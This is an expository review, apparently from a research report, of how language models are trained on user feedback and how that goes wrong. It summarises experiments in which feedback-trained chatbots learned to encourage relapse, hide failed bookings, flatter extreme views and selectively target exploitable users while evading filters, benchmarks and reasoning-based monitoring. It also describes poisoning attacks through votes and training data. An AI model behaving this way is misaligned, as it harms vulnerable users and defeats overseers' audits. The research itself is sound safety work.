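If this is right, Liu and colleagues' results may be too pessimistic, since they also relied on automated judges. But the evidence is much stronger for planted errors than for real complaints. In real conversations, a revision counted as successful if a model judged that the revision had addressed the user's complaint. Human annotators agreed with those judgments at a level of 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 for planted errors. Some of the judge's apparent mistakes may therefore be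 mistakes in the labels. The experiment tested only whether models could revise an answer, and didn't train them on the feedback.

Jin and colleagues trained on user feedback and got better results than Liu and colleagues. They had Llama-3.1-8B rewrite its answers using users' follow-up messages, then trained it to prefer the rewrites to the originals. They also gave the model a summary of each user's preferences, drawn from that person's earlier conversations. To evaluate the model, they had OpenAI's o3 compare its answers with ChatGPT's original ones. Llama won 32.5% of these comparisons before training, 46.3% after training on rewrites that ignored the feedback, and 52.0% after training on rewrites that used it. Training on rewrites without feedback therefore raised the win rate by about 14 points, and using the feedback added about 6 more.

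The gain also depended on filtering. A separate reward model discarded rewrites that it scored below the original, and a further filter removed low-quality examples. Without filtering, training on feedback added only 2.5 points, compared with about 23 with it. Users' complaints helped identify answers worth rewriting, but the system needed another source of judgement to decide which rewrites to keep. The researchers had also replaced ChatGPT's side of the conversations with new Llama answers, so the users were complaining about text that Llama hadn't written. On-policy data, in which users respond to the model being trained, would avoid this mismatch. Feedback from 1,268 users also produced better results than the same amount from 10.

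Tencent's code completion system learns from the code users end up with instead of what they say. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system records the code before and after the cursor, waits until the programmer has finished working between them, and takes whatever code is there as the right answer. Another language model shortens that code to the piece the programmer needed at the time. Training on this data raised the share of suggestions that programmers accepted from 25.7% to 35.7%. The method can learn from ignored suggestions as well as accepted ones. *Echo* treats the final code as verified because programmers are responsible for it, but they can still leave bugs in it.

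### Why silence is not a negative label

Most feedback systems have no final code to examine, only reactions to a few of the responses. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two statistical problems with such data. First, the absence of a reaction isn't a negative label, since a satisfied user may read an answer and move on. Second, some kinds of response get more reactions than others. For example, people often copy a useful factual answer into a document but rarely copy part of a friendly chat, even one they enjoyed.

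Here is an invented example of the first problem. Suppose good answers draw a thumbs-up 0.2% of the time and mediocre ones 0.05%. A chatbot gives a million answers, half of them good. The good answers receive 1,000 thumbs-up and the mediocre ones 250, so a thumbs-up favours "good" by four to one:

$$\frac{P(\text{reaction}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{reaction}\mid\text{mediocre})}=\frac{0.002}{0.0005}=4.$$

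For silence, the ratio is

$$\frac{1-0.002}{1-0.0005}\approx 0.9985.$$

A reaction raises the probability that an answer is good from 50% to 80%, while silence lowers it to 49.96%. A company that treated silence as disapproval would label 499,000 of the 500,000 good answers as bad.

To see the second problem, suppose jokes draw ten times as many reactions as other answers. A mediocre joke would then get a thumbs-up 0.5% of the time, and a good explanation of a tax form 0.2%. A reward model that predicts reactions will score the joke higher. More data won't help, because the model would only learn these misleading rates more precisely.

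### How ImplicitRM corrects for silence

Wang and colleagues' method, ImplicitRM, separates two questions: whether the user was satisfied, and whether they were in a position to react. They write the observed reaction as

$$Y = Y^{*}\,T,$$

where $Y^{*}$ is 1 if the user is satisfied, $T$ is 1 if the user would show it, and $Y$ is 1 only if both are. The method works as follows:

1. A language model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers.
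2. One small network uses these numbers to estimate $p$, the probability that the user was satisfied. Another estimates $q$, the probability that a satisfied user would react.
3. Every answer with a reaction counts as satisfying. Every silent answer is divided between three possibilities: the user was satisfied but passive, dissatisfied but would have reacted to a better answer, or dissatisfied and passive.
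4. Both networks train on these fractional labels, and the process repeats with their new estimates.

For a silent answer, the share that counts as satisfied is

$$P(Y^{*}=1\mid Y=0)=\frac{p(1-q)}{1-pq}.$$

Silence is stronger evidence of dissatisfaction when satisfied users usually react. Suppose the method initially estimates a 60% chance that the user was satisfied. In a friendly chat where only 10% of satisfied users react, silence lowers the estimate to 57%. For a factual answer that 90% of satisfied users would copy, silence lowers it to 13%.

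Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three datasets with known labels, hiding some of the labels to imitate silence. They measured how much of the variation in the true labels each reward model explained. A naive model that treated silence as disapproval explained 12%, 15% and 55% on the three datasets, while ImplicitRM explained 31%, 52% and 79%. The best existing alternative on each dataset came within 3 to 5 percentage points of ImplicitRM, so most of the improvement came from no longer treating silence as disapproval. The researchers also used the reward models to train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. One chatbot's safety score on HarmBench, a collection of such requests, was 0.84 with the naive model and 0.93 with ImplicitRM.

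These simulations were easier than a real product in two ways. Between 10% and 90% of satisfied users reacted, whereas Google's developers rated 0.6% of turns and hearts at Meta were even rarer. The chance of a reaction also depended on whether the user was satisfied, not on the type of response, so the tests did not reproduce the difference in how often users react to jokes and to help with tax forms.

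The correction also depends on several assumptions. Every reaction must mean satisfaction, which rules out misclicks and dishonest feedback. In the invented example, a fifth of the thumbs-up went to mediocre answers, and ImplicitRM would have counted all of those answers as good. For a given prompt and response, users' satisfaction must also be independent of their willingness to react. This assumption fails if people who like an answer are more inclined to press buttons. Wang and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased only if its estimates of the groups are correct.

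That last condition is hard to check, because the logs show only the product $pq$. The reaction rate is 9% if 90% of users are satisfied and 10% of those react, but also if 10% are satisfied and 90% of those react. The equations treat $p$ and $q$ symmetrically, so they can't be used to distinguish these cases. A company could ask a random sample of silent users whether they were satisfied, but it would have to account for those who didn't answer.

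### Who is missing from the data

ImplicitRM is a way to reinterpret missing feedback in the logs, but it can't account for people whose conversations never reach the training data. OpenAI, for example, leaves business customers' conversations out of training by default, and other users can opt out. If lawyers and hospital staff mostly use business accounts, consumer feedback may reveal little about the errors that matter to them. The public logs also have gaps, since WildChat's users agreed to share their conversations and many LMSYS users came to test models.

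People who give up on a product are also missing from the data. Nam and colleagues included only developers who had made more than ten requests, a threshold based on the median. This excluded roughly half of all users, including anyone who tried the assistant a few times and abandoned it. Even within the sample, developers who didn't return in the second month had tended to write more negative messages in the first. The correlation was weak (0.15), but it suggests that a company that trains only on recent feedback gets less of it from dissatisfied users.

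The group that gives feedback can also change as the model improves. *Who's in Charge?* found that the share of rated conversations with potential for distortion rose during 2025. The researchers could not identify the cause. One possibility they raise is that better models made fewer basic mistakes, so fewer people left ratings to complain, and conversations with vulnerable users became a larger share of rated conversations. A reward model trained on these ratings would increasingly learn from such conversations.

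### Training on the model's own text

Conversation logs also contain the model's own writing, and training on it can make later models worse. Shumailov and colleagues (*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, 2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a new dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Rare content disappeared first, and later models produced nonsense. The ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church building with a list of jackrabbits. Rare content disappears partly because of sampling. If 1% of a model's answers are of some unusual kind, a random sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of containing none of that kind, and a model trained only on a sample with none has no examples to learn from.

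Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that this experiment discarded most or all of the original data in each round. They kept the original data and added each generation's output to it. In a simple regression model, the error after $n$ rounds is proportional to $n$ if new data replace the old, but if the data accumulate it is proportional to

$$1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2},$$

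which never exceeds 1.65. Experiments with language models and image generators also found that accumulating data prevented collapse.

The debate has since moved from whether collapse is inevitable to how much outside information training needs. Keeping the original data stops errors from growing without limit, but it doesn't make generated text as useful as human text. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob and colleagues showed that in regression models, even a small share of generated data can stop performance from improving as the dataset grows. In 2026, Dong and colleagues still cited the risk of collapse as a reason to learn from real use.

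Product feedback adds outside information because users reject or correct some of the model's text. This can prevent the aimless drift that Shumailov and colleagues observed, but repeated selection by users narrowed the output to a single kind of picture in Wei and colleagues' simulation. When a programmer accepts code unchanged, Tencent's system adds it to the next training set as the right answer, even though the model wrote all of it. A company could record which characters the model and the programmer each wrote, and give more weight to the programmer's corrections.

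## Experiments with simulated users: models that learn to manipulate for approval

Logs of users' reactions to a chatbot can't show how training on those reactions would change it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) by repeatedly training chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from simulated users. The chatbots learned to encourage drug use, hide failed bookings and agree with extreme political views when this won approval. The term "feedback gaming" comes from this paper.

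### How the simulation worked

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations, such as a smoker asking whether it is too late to quit. In each round, the chatbot responded to a sample of these situations, and a language model played the user and rated each response from 1 to 10. In most settings, Llama-3-8B-Instruct also played the user.

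The researchers labeled the best-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, and ignored the rest. They then trained the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes approved responses more likely and disapproved ones less likely. Unlike standard RLHF, KTO can learn from votes on single responses, which products usually collect. To simulate live training, the researchers repeated these steps on new conversations from the updated chatbot until ratings stopped rising.

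### What the chatbots learned

In the first setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about a problem such as gambling, drinking or theft, and rated it highly if it supported what they were tempted to do. The chatbot learned to give that support. One user, a pharmacist, was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called this a temporary loan and praised her for being proactive.

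In the second setting, a user asked for help booking a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking software returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, and the chatbot learned three ways to avoid mentioning them. It claimed the booking had succeeded, acted as if it had never tried to book, or cast doubt on the plan, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Its instructions encouraged it to hide errors by stating that users would not know about an error unless it told them. But they also forbade it to give ticket details that hadn't come from a successful search, so inventing a booking broke its rules.

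The third setting involved people who were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. If they went ahead, the simulation had them enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and users became much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic for harmful choices to lead so consistently to better ratings.

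Finally, users asked political questions that revealed their own views, which ranged from socialist to alt-right. The chatbot tended to agree with them before training, and it learned to agree strongly even with the most extreme views.

The original Llama had behaved well, apart from some of its advice on risky choices and this political agreement. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Williams and colleagues saw the same pattern in three sizes of Google's Gemma-2, the largest with 27 billion weights.

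### Why 2% of users can be enough

Not everyone who talks to a therapy chatbot wants encouragement to relapse, so Williams and colleagues divided their simulated users into two groups. Exploitable users rewarded harmful encouragement, while the others rewarded good advice. The chatbot saw notes about each user, as it might in a product with a memory feature. The notes described exploitable users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while behaving appropriately with almost everyone else.

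An invented example shows the incentive. Suppose that ordinary users give honesty a score of +1 and harmful flattery −1, while the exploitable 2% do the reverse. A chatbot that is honest with everyone earns an average of

$$0.98\times 1+0.02\times(-1)=0.96.$$

One that flatters everyone earns −0.96. But a chatbot that flatters only the exploitable users earns

$$0.98\times 1+0.02\times 1=1.00.$$

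The average rises by only 0.04, but in conversations with exploitable users, flattery scores 2 points higher than honesty. Training can therefore strongly reward flattery in those conversations without changing how the chatbot treats anyone else.

A company would have trouble noticing. Average satisfaction has gone up, and an auditor who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a probability of

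$$0.98^{50}\approx 0.36$$

of seeing no exploitable user at all. The auditor would need to read 149 conversations for a 95% chance of including at least one, and would then have to recognise the problem from that single example.

Tailoring responses to users increases the chatbot's reward only if it can tell users apart. If the probability that a user is exploitable is $q$, the average reward is $2q-1$ for flattery and $1-2q$ for honesty, so flattery is rewarded more only when $q$ is above one half. If $q$ starts at 2%, a clue must be more than 49 times as common among exploitable users as among others to raise it above one half. One remark will rarely be that informative, but two independent clues that are each eight times as common among exploitable users would be enough. A chatbot with access to months of conversations has many chances to collect such clues.

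The notes in the experiment made exploitable users easy to identify, so Williams and colleagues tried removing the notes, with half of the users exploitable. When the two groups' opening messages differed only subtly, the chatbot struggled to tell the groups apart after one message but had no trouble after two. When the opening messages were identical, it learned to ask for clues during the conversation and use them, though less reliably. It gave harmful responses in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with other users.

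In another version, the notes contained only each user's favourite colour, which was red for exploitable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned to target users who liked red faster than it had learned to target users described as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the original model more careful. An auditor who checks only how a chatbot treats visibly vulnerable people could therefore miss the group it has learned to exploit.

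### How the chatbots justified their advice

Williams and colleagues also asked a trained therapy chatbot to write out its reasoning before answering. One simulated user, Pedro, had been off methamphetamine for three days and wondered whether a small dose would help him get through his shifts. When the notes about him described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, it wrote that it had to validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy", and told him to take the drug. It warned him against a relapse and suggested exercise or meditation when the notes described him as open to other ways of managing stress.

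The chatbot almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In the most extreme test, the notes said thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill him, but only one of 20 responses advised against taking it. Others claimed the doctors were wrong, or misread the notes as saying he would die without the drug. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" because reinforcement learning (RL) had distorted the reasoning to fit the rewarded answer. Training had not included any written reasoning, so the distortion was a side effect.

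These passages do not prove that the chatbot intended to manipulate people. The instructions repeatedly told it to look for a deeper motive behind each goal it gave, so it may have invented some. Written reasoning can also differ from the process that produces an answer. Still, the result suggests that people who monitor a chatbot by reading its reasoning may find a caring explanation for dangerous advice.

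### Why safety data and filtering fell short

Williams and colleagues tried to reduce the harm by mixing ordinary safety training into every round. Human judgements about safe and harmful answers made up as much as 75% of the training data, but this barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting, probably because the two kinds of training didn't conflict much. A chatbot can learn to refuse dangerous requests in general and still encourage a user whose notes contain the right clue.

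Filtering the training data worked better. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to identify harmful conversations and removed them, whatever rating the user had given. They tested filters based on a simple instruction, a long list of principles and a five-point harm scale, and also tried using the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. These filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was best in every setting, and combining them didn't reliably add their benefits.

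In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead. In one conversation, a user who wanted to visit Bali had mentioned worrying about monkeys. When the flight search failed, the chatbot planned to suggest other dates or destinations with fewer monkeys. Users would probably have discovered eventually that a ticket didn't exist, but they might never learn that the chatbot had talked them out of a trip because of a software error. The judge had access to the error and to instructions that hiding one was deceptive, yet it let much of this behaviour through.

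In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. A filter that makes few obvious mistakes can still leave enough borderline examples for training to amplify the harmful behaviour in them.

### Why the benchmarks missed it

Williams and colleagues found that what a chatbot learned in one setting sometimes carried over to another. For example, one trained to give advice on risky choices also lied about bookings. They therefore expected standard tests to expose their worst chatbots, but scores on two tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity often hardly changed after training. The therapy chatbot trained with 2% exploitable users scored the same as the original model. Adding safety data improved some scores without fixing the behaviour.

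One of the sycophancy tests asked quiz questions and added a remark such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. The other asked for feedback on work that the user claimed to have written or to like. The toxicity test had the model finish sentences and checked the results for offensive language, which warm encouragement to take drugs need not contain. None of the tests presented a drug-dependent user who wanted permission to relapse.

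A judge model could recognise the more blatant behaviour when it read conversations like those used in training, but only the company has access to such conversations. An outside tester would have to guess which clues the chatbot has learned.

### Whether real people are misled

In another 2024 experiment, Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested trained models on real people (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*). They asked 35 experienced readers to judge answers about long passages within three minutes, and ten students with programming experience to judge code within ten minutes. The raters knew their job was to judge the answers, so they resembled annotators more than product users.

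Training raised by 6 to 14 percentage points the share of answers that people approved, but the answers were hardly more accurate. People also became worse at spotting mistakes. For programming problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, they accepted 29.6% of the original programs and 47.9% of the later ones. For questions about passages, the acceptance rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another.

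The trained models defended wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics, and with more consistent arguments. The programming model, which was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, learned to write tangled code that passed the few tests people wrote themselves but failed harder ones. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, accuracy improved and the models misled people much less often.

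Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later found serious problems in the experiment's code, which they describe in the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable, and it didn't show the reward model the passage at all. Neither the reward model nor the model being trained had much chance of learning what was true, so training could reward little besides sounding right. When the three researchers ran the original code, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

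Chandna and colleagues then supplied the missing text, switched to a newer Llama model and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of correctness. When they kept the newer model but brought back the missing-text problems, accuracy barely improved, but the reward hacking was still absent, so the original result depended on more than the missing text. They repeated only one of the three training experiments and none of the tests on people. In the programming experiment, the code also cut short about a third of the problems, but they doubt that this explains most of the effect.

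Wen and his co-authors defend the setup as realistic in a response included in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They argue that many companies shorten text to save computing power, and that people with limited time can't check every answer against a long document.

This dispute weakens the evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but people still accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. The experiment is best read as a test of what happens when a model is rewarded for convincing people and neither it nor the reward model can find out the truth. Product feedback creates similar conditions when users ask for help with things they can't check.

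The dispute also affects the earlier simulations, because Williams and colleagues had cited Wen and colleagues' human study as support for their results. They argued that annotators should be harder to manipulate than users, so the effect on users could be even larger. Carroll, a lead author of the simulation paper, thus helped undermine some of the evidence it relied on. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that training on user feedback has caused such problems in real products.

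### Training for sales, votes and engagement

Companies may also train models on what people buy or click. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts for audiences of 20 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini. In each comparison, the audience chose between two messages, and the researchers trained the model on the winner. A second method also trained the model to predict the audience's comments.

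The headline results are large percentage increases in harmful content. With the second method, disinformation in the social media posts of Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, rose by 188.6%. The underlying rates put these increases in proportion:

| Share of messages with the problem, before and after training | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
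| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

El and Zou tested each model on 1,024 products, candidates or news stories, so the rise in Qwen's disinformation amounts to about 32 extra posts. Its sales pitches contained only about four more misrepresentations. Nine of the ten rates rose even though the models had instructions to stay truthful, but the size of the increase depended heavily on the model and the task. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate.

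El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after. People preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), so an improvement learned from simulated customers can carry over to real ones. Most of that advantage probably came from better writing or other legitimate persuasion rather than dishonesty, since fewer than 3% of the trained model's pitches contained a detected misrepresentation.

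Some of the false claims may also have been guesses rather than deception. In one example, a pitch said a watch case was made of silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) treats hallucination and deception as separate possible sources of such fabrications. The distinction matters to a developer choosing a remedy, even though the effect on the buyer is the same.

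### What happened with other models

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted the therapy, advice and political settings and tested 11 models with between 0.5 and 14 billion weights. Half of the simulated users were exploitable. The researchers scored how harmful each response was and measured selective harm as

$$\text{harm to exploitable users}-\text{harm to other users}.$$

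In the therapy setting, larger models became less selectively harmful, with a correlation between size and harm of −0.84 on a scale from −1 to 1. In the advice and politics settings, larger models became more so, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72.

To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues gradually made the advice setting more like the therapy one. Telling the chatbot that it was a therapist was enough to break the link between model size and harm. The results came close to those in the therapy setting only after they also described vulnerable users explicitly and removed differences in writing style. Larger models seem to respond better to clear warnings, but they are also better at detecting when a user's tone invites flattery.

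In the therapy setting, two models with 7 billion weights and no safety training became about as harmful as the smallest chatbots, while safety-trained models of the same size showed little or no harm. The training method may also have helped protect them. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five responses to the same prompt, so a model could learn only from behaviour it already produced fairly often. Williams and colleagues chose the conversations with the most extreme ratings from a large pool, which allowed a rare harmful response to enter the training data.

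Tests before training poorly predicted how the models would behave afterward. Three of the Qwen models initially treated both groups of users equally well, but one of them ended up more selectively harmful than the two smallest. Most of the seven safety benchmarks that Eshuijs and colleagues examined didn't predict the outcome either. A sycophancy benchmark predicted it in the advice setting, where the chatbot had to infer what the user wanted to hear, but not in the therapy setting.

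### How much simulated users can prove

A sceptic could object that the experiment's design produced these results. Williams and colleagues told the simulated users what to like, such as having the chatbot "affirm their decision to overspend", and the chatbot learned to do it. The simulated votes also covered an eighth of all conversations and matched the user's preferences exactly, whereas real votes are much rarer and noisier.

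Simulated users also have weaknesses. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulated users often agree with a model's mistakes, which training can exploit. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), an agent trained with a very predictable simulated user earned higher rewards but did worse on a separate test than one trained with a more varied user. A chatbot might therefore learn to please Llama in ways that wouldn't work on a person. Eshuijs and colleagues found low agreement between their simulated user's ratings and those of a second language model.

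Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible situations, not to estimate how often it does. The 2% result is central to their defence because it suggests that only a small minority of real users would need to reward harmful behaviour for manipulation to emerge. They also argue that deploying manipulative chatbots to real people and retraining them on the responses would be expensive and ethically doubtful. As for the size of the models, they expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective.

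The first part of this reply is convincing. Nobody had told the chatbots to target a minority or to replace lies with gentle discouragement, and the simulations showed how filters and benchmarks can fail. There is also evidence that some real users reward similar behaviour. Claude's users gave potentially distorting conversations a higher rate of thumbs-up than average, and Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that models trained to predict thumbs-up favoured flattery.

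The prediction about stronger models is less well supported. The largest model in any of these experiments was the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2 from 2024, and Eshuijs and colleagues found that size can help or hurt. They leave open what would happen with frontier models.

A company could test the 2% argument without exposing anyone to a manipulative chatbot. Its existing logs contain some harmful responses, so it could measure how many users rated them highly and how well those users' stored memories predict their ratings. If the memories predict the ratings poorly, a chatbot would gain little from tailoring its behaviour. If they predict them well, the company would know which conversations to audit before it trained on any of the ratings.

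## Attack experiments: users who manipulate the feedback

The simulated users in the previous section voted for responses they liked. A dishonest user can instead vote for whatever they want the chatbot to tell other people, which is a form of feedback poisoning. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested how much one user could achieve with only prompts and votes. In the simulation, a few hundred malicious votes made a small model favour false claims and write insecure code, even when other people asked it ordinary questions.

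In an earlier attack, the attacker controlled the model's training responses as well as the preferences between them. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, changed how a model wrote about a chosen subject by adding malicious examples equal to 1–5% of the preference data. In a product, the model writes the responses, so Hillel and colleagues' attacker phrased requests to make the model state a falsehood some of the time, and approved the response when it did. OpenAI's GPT-5 stated the planted claim in 43% of such trials, so getting a model to state the falsehood also works on a much stronger model, although the researchers did not train GPT-5 on the results.

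### Why votes can change facts

Preference training has a reputation for adjusting a model's tone and leaving its knowledge alone. But a thumbs-up applies to the whole response, so training makes its content more likely along with its wording. Hillel and colleagues used KTO, the method from the manipulation experiments, and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses. Both methods adjust the quantity

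$$r=\log\frac{p_{\text{now}}}{p_{\text{start}}},$$

where $p_{\text{now}}$ is the probability that the model in training would give the full response to that prompt, and $p_{\text{start}}$ is the same probability for a fixed copy from before training. Approval pushes $r$ up. If the probability of a false sentence rises from 1% to 10%, $r$ rises from 0 to about 2.3, exactly as it would for a polite greeting. The model also uses the same weights to answer other prompts, so a claim that wins approval in one conversation can become more likely in others.

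The researchers first put false answers directly into the training data to measure how much preference training could change a model in the best case for an attacker. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 93% of open-ended answers. This shows that preference training can teach a model falsehoods, but the attacker in this test could write the responses.

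### Three demonstrations

The main experiments used Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and 2,000 rated responses, 200 of them malicious. One set of votes promoted claims that invented animals exist, and another promoted false financial news, such as a sudden stock market crash. A third promoted code that connected to a financial website without checking the site's identity, which could let a criminal intercept the data. The table shows how often the trained model gave the attacker's preferred answer.

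| What the votes promoted | Multiple-choice questions | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | 5% → 65% | Went back to its original answers |
| False financial news | 34% → 81% | Went back to its original answers |
| Insecure code | 53% after training | 60% after training |

The multiple-choice questions offered one sound answer and one planted answer, so 53% is barely above chance. The 60% in open-ended coding is more worrying, because that is how people use a coding assistant. On open-ended questions about the animals and the news, the model went back to its original answers, even when 40% of 5,000 examples were malicious. But in a preliminary run with 5,000 malicious examples out of 10,000, the falsehood appeared in 16% of answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something a model already does is easier than overwriting what it knows. Most people ask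 chatbots open questions, so the multiple-choice results probably overstate the danger to factual answers.

The size of the effect also depended on the training method. With DPO, the researchers report an effect of 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. They call this comparable to the effect with KTO, but it is much smaller. Scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed in any of the experiments, so a company that relied on such tests would not notice the attack.

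### Would honest votes drown out the attacker?

When Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 malicious examples about financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. The number of malicious examples mattered more than their share of the data. The researchers think this is because malicious votes all push the model in the same direction and honest votes on other subjects don't counteract them.

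Research on other kinds of training data partly supports this. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. However, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker may need to add a large number of false preferences to a fixed dataset to succeed. The two findings are compatible, since some of an attacker's goals can be much easier to achieve than others.

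These results don't show what 100 dishonest votes would do among millions of honest ones. A company with that much feedback might train on a random 1% of it, which would include only one of the 100 on average. The ordinary examples in the experiment also came from a general-purpose public dataset, whereas a popular chatbot would have honest users voting on answers about the stock market. Filtering could also help, because the malicious prompts looked unusual and resembled one another, though an attacker could vary them. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not test.

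A company could test whether users can manipulate its model through feedback by planting dishonest votes from its own test accounts and training a copy of the model, which it never releases, on the resulting data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) takes a similar approach to web text, tracking planted passages to see whether they survive collection and filtering. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise exercises in which security companies try to poison frontier models.

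### Attacks on real systems

The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew 16 hours later because it was posting racist and sexist messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack, but many of the worst messages came from users telling Tay to repeat their words, and Microsoft never made clear whether that ability was built in or learned. Some offensive replies went beyond simple repetition. For example, Tay denied the Holocaust when someone asked about it. The episode shows that people will try to corrupt a chatbot for fun, but it is weak evidence that they changed what the model learned.

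Spammers have a strong motive to manipulate feedback. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes at least four large attempts within a few months to skew Gmail's spam filter. The spammers reported huge numbers of their own emails as "not spam". A business that wants a chatbot to recommend its products would have a similar reason to vote dishonestly on the chatbot's answers.

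Banerjee and Aarne also describe a successful attack on a language model in 2025. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, which let users bypass the model's safety rules. The attack used web text rather than votes, but one person carried it out alone.

### Separating helpers from trolls

When Meta released BlenderBot 3 in 2022, a chatbot whose messages the public could rate, it had to deal with dishonest users. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in which simulated users labelled messages as safe or unsafe. Half were honest "helpers" and half were "trolls" who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. A classifier trained on everyone's labels misclassified 31% of new messages, compared with 4% when all the users were honest.

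The researchers then trained models on parts of the data and used them to check the labels in the rest. Removing individual labels that disagreed with the models' predictions reduced the error rate to 19%. When the researchers also removed all labels from users who disagreed too often, the error rate fell to 12%, fairly close to the 8% they could have reached with perfect knowledge of the trolls.

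The filters failed against trolls who submitted only subtly unsafe messages and marked them all as safe. Five of the six filters raised the error rate, from 21% to between 28% and 38%, and the sixth made no difference. One likely reason is that the data contained no correctly labelled messages of that kind to learn from. An attacker who promotes a falsehood on an obscure subject has the same advantage, because few honest users will have voted on it.

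*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) applied the user-level filter to 94,428 real votes on BlenderBot's messages. A reward model trained on all the votes matched annotators' judgements 80.7% of the time, and filtering raised this to 82.0%. The small gain may mean that most of the votes were honest, or that the filter missed many dishonest ones.

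About 30% of participants had tried to trick the chatbot or sent it toxic messages. Even in these adversarial conversations, annotators approved 81% of the messages that received a thumbs-up, and Xu and colleagues concluded that much of this feedback was genuine. That is a reason not to discard people's votes merely because they were rude to a chatbot. But annotators also approved 77% of the unrated messages in the same conversations, so a thumbs-up there added little information. In ordinary conversations, they approved 92% of the messages with a thumbs-up and 85% of the unrated ones.

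### What the defences cost

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out that much of the research on unreliable preferences assumes random mistakes, whereas an attacker chooses which comparisons to corrupt. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* proposes a version of DPO designed to withstand a limited number of deliberately reversed labels.

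*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who misreport their preferences to get a model they like better. It proves that any training method that never rewards lying achieves, in the worst case, at most $1/k$ of the best possible average benefit to $k$ raters, or 1% with 100 raters. Under extra assumptions, using the median of raters' estimated preferences nearly removes the incentive to lie and loses much less of that benefit.

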